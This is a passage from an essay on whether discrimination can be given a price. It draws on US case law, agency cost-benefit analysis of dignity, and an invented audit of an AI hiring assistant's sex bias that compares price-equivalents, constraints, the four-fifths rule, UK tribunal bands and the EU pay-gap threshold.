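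The Court extended the principle in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991), where a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. It held that the extra cost of employing women does not justify refusing to hire them. But it left open the case where the cost would threaten the survival of the business, and three justices thought cost could sometimes count towards a defence. Cost is therefore a very weak defence in this area of American law, though perhaps not a useless one.

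The test in *Manhart* also applies to audits of matched résumés. The Court asked whether the employer would have treated the same person differently if her sex had been different, and an auditor asks the same kind of question when she changes only the name on a résumé. If the answer changes, a price-equivalent of $20 does not excuse the difference, just as the actuarial tables did not excuse the pension fund's unequal treatment of women.

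The Supreme Court did consider cost when it decided the remedy. The lower courts had ordered the department to refund the extra contributions, and the Court reversed that order, partly because such refunds could harm pension funds across the country. Cost had played no part in its decision that the department had discriminated. An auditor could likewise ignore cost when deciding whether a system has discriminated, and consider it when deciding what should be done about past discrimination.

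### Five cents for dignity

Governments have come close to pricing equal treatment when they justify new regulations. In 2011 President Obama issued an executive order allowing American agencies to consider human dignity when weighing costs and benefits. Posner recalls in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky* that many commentators worried, or hoped, that agencies would use dignity to justify expensive rules that would otherwise fail a cost-benefit test.

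For its rules against prison rape, the Justice Department put a money value on preventing sexual abuse, which came to hundreds of thousands of dollars for each of the most serious assaults. It drew on estimates of what people would pay to prevent such crimes and of what would compensate the victims. It discussed dignity separately, as a benefit it could not quantify.

For its rules on access for disabled people, the department instead calculated that one type of accessible bathroom would be worth its cost if disabled people valued the added safety and independence, and being spared stigma and humiliation, at slightly less than 5 cents per use.

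That is a break-even figure. Suppose a requirement costs $5 million a year more than the benefits an agency can measure, such as time saved, and disabled people will use the bathrooms 100 million times a year. The shortfall is then 5 cents per use. The agency only has to decide whether dignity is worth at least that much, not exactly how much it is worth. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has written widely on regulation, recommends this method for values that agencies can't quantify. He suggests that they measure the benefits they can, acknowledge the ones they can't, and then ask how large the unmeasured benefits would have to be to justify the cost.

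Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* (2014), argues that agencies should consider dignity but not price it. One of her reasons is practical. The 5 cents covers safety and independence as well as humiliation, so even if people said in a survey that they would pay more, their answers would not show how much they value dignity alone. An audit that changes several cues at once has the same problem, because its results don't show which cue mattered.

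Bayefsky objects to pricing dignity mainly because a price assigns it the wrong kind of value, even if the amount is generous. A sale at a fair price leaves neither side with a legitimate complaint. But if an agency decides that a protection for disabled people is too expensive, she thinks the people who go without it still have one. Stating the cost in dollars and describing the loss of dignity in words makes clear that their complaint remains.

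One objection is that the agency's decision implies a price even if the agency never states one. If it rejects a rule that would cost 5 cents per use, it has decided that avoiding the humiliation is worth less than 5 cents. Bayefsky accepts that the two approaches can lead to the same decision, but thinks that how an agency describes its decision matters in itself. Another scholar, Arden Rowell, thinks agencies should report what people are willing to pay as a partial measure of a value, because leaving out the number may suggest that people would pay nothing. Bayefsky answers that someone who refuses to put a price on a good may still be willing to spend a lot on it.

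Her argument is stronger for reports than for budgets. An agency that never calculates the price its decisions imply may spend $100 per use to protect dignity in one building and refuse to spend 5 cents per use in another, without noticing. A break-even figure would reveal the inconsistency, and the agency would not have to treat that figure as the value of dignity.

She also discusses the comparison with damages. Courts award damages for deaths and injuries that few people would want to price, but they do so partly to deter others. They also award them after finding that somebody did wrong, whereas a price-equivalent involves no such finding. The law doesn't let a defendant buy permission to injure people by paying damages.

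### One audit, five verdicts

There are several ways to report discrimination without letting a price decide how serious it is. To compare them, suppose an auditor gives a hiring assistant 1,000 résumés with men's names and 1,000 matching ones with women's names. The assistant selects 300 of the men and 255 of the women for interviews. It suggests an average salary of $60,000 for the men and $58,500 for the women. Each résumé states the pay the applicant wants, and a woman has to ask for $2,000 a year less than a man to have the same chance of an interview. An unrelated fault makes the assistant mark down résumés in an unusual font by the equivalent of $5,000 a year.

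An auditor who ranked faults by their price-equivalents would tell the developer to fix the font first.

An auditor who treated non-discrimination as a constraint would require that sex not affect the result at all. The women's selection rate is 4.5 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8.4 points, so the assistant breaches the constraint, and she would fix this before the effect of the font. She would use the size of the gap only to decide which of several breaches to repair first. But no experiment can show that the gap is exactly zero, so she has to choose a margin small enough to ignore, and a small margin requires a lot of data. To estimate the gap to within one point either way, she would need about 16,000 résumés for each sex, if the answers are independent.

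American agencies have traditionally used the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. They generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 25.5% divided by 30%, or 85%, so the assistant passes. But the rule is a rough test for requirements that are neutral on their face, such as a minimum height, which may exclude more women than men. It was never meant to let an employer reject up to a fifth of the women because they are women. A smaller harm can also fail the test when a larger one passes. If the assistant selected only 30 of the men and 22 of the women, the ratio would be 73% and it would fail, although the bias would deny an interview to eight women instead of 45.

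British employment tribunals compensate people for injured feelings using three bands, which the Court of Appeal set out in 2002. The tribunals' presidents update the amounts each year. For claims brought in the year from April 2025, the lower band ran from £1,200 to £12,100, the middle one up to £36,400 and the upper one up to £60,700. A single rejection would probably fall in the lower band, while a long campaign of harassment belongs in the upper one. The bands depend on how serious the treatment was, not on what the victim earns, so they avoid undervaluing people on low pay. Tribunals award lost earnings separately.

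Bands are more useful for compensating discrimination than for finding it. If the 1,000 women were real applicants, the assistant would have rejected 745 of them, and nobody could tell which 45 it would have selected had they been men. If all 45 could prove their claims, awards in the lower band would total between £54,000 and about £545,000. If none could, the total would be zero, even though the assistant would be just as biased.

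The EU Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, requires some employers to carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives. This applies to an employer with at least 100 workers if average pay for women and men in the same category differs by at least 5%, the employer can't justify the difference on neutral grounds, and it doesn't correct it within six months. The assistant's suggested salaries differ by 2.5%, so a regulator who borrowed the 5% threshold would take no action. The largest gap that Keita and colleagues found, 2.82%, is also below the threshold. Under the directive, though, a 5% gap triggers an investigation of actual pay, and a woman can still bring an equal pay claim over a smaller difference.

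| Method | Result for the invented audit | What the auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Price-equivalent | $2,000 for sex, $5,000 for the font | Fix the font first |
| Constraint | Women's selection rate 4.5 points lower | Breach, fix the sex bias first |
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio of 85% | Pass |
| UK bands | Probably the lower band | Compensation for each woman who proves a claim |
| EU pay threshold | Gap of 2.5% | No pay assessment |

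The constraint is the best of these methods for matched résumés, because the auditor has already ruled out every legitimate reason for a difference. The ratio and the pay threshold are better for monitoring real applicants and employees, whose qualifications differ, so a small gap may have an innocent explanation. In either case, a pass does not show that the model treats people equally.

Ranking the breaches still requires a judgement. Suppose the assistant also selects disabled applicants 9 points less often than others, and that 10,000 women but only 500 disabled people apply each year. Women would lose 450 interviews a year to bias, and disabled applicants would lose 45. A developer who counts lost interviews would start with the bias against women, while one who looks at how much worse each person's chances are would start with the bias against disabled applicants. If removing the bias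 against women costs $90,000, the break-even figure is $200 for each interview restored in the first year. The developer can use this figure to plan the work, but not as a reason to leave the bias in place.
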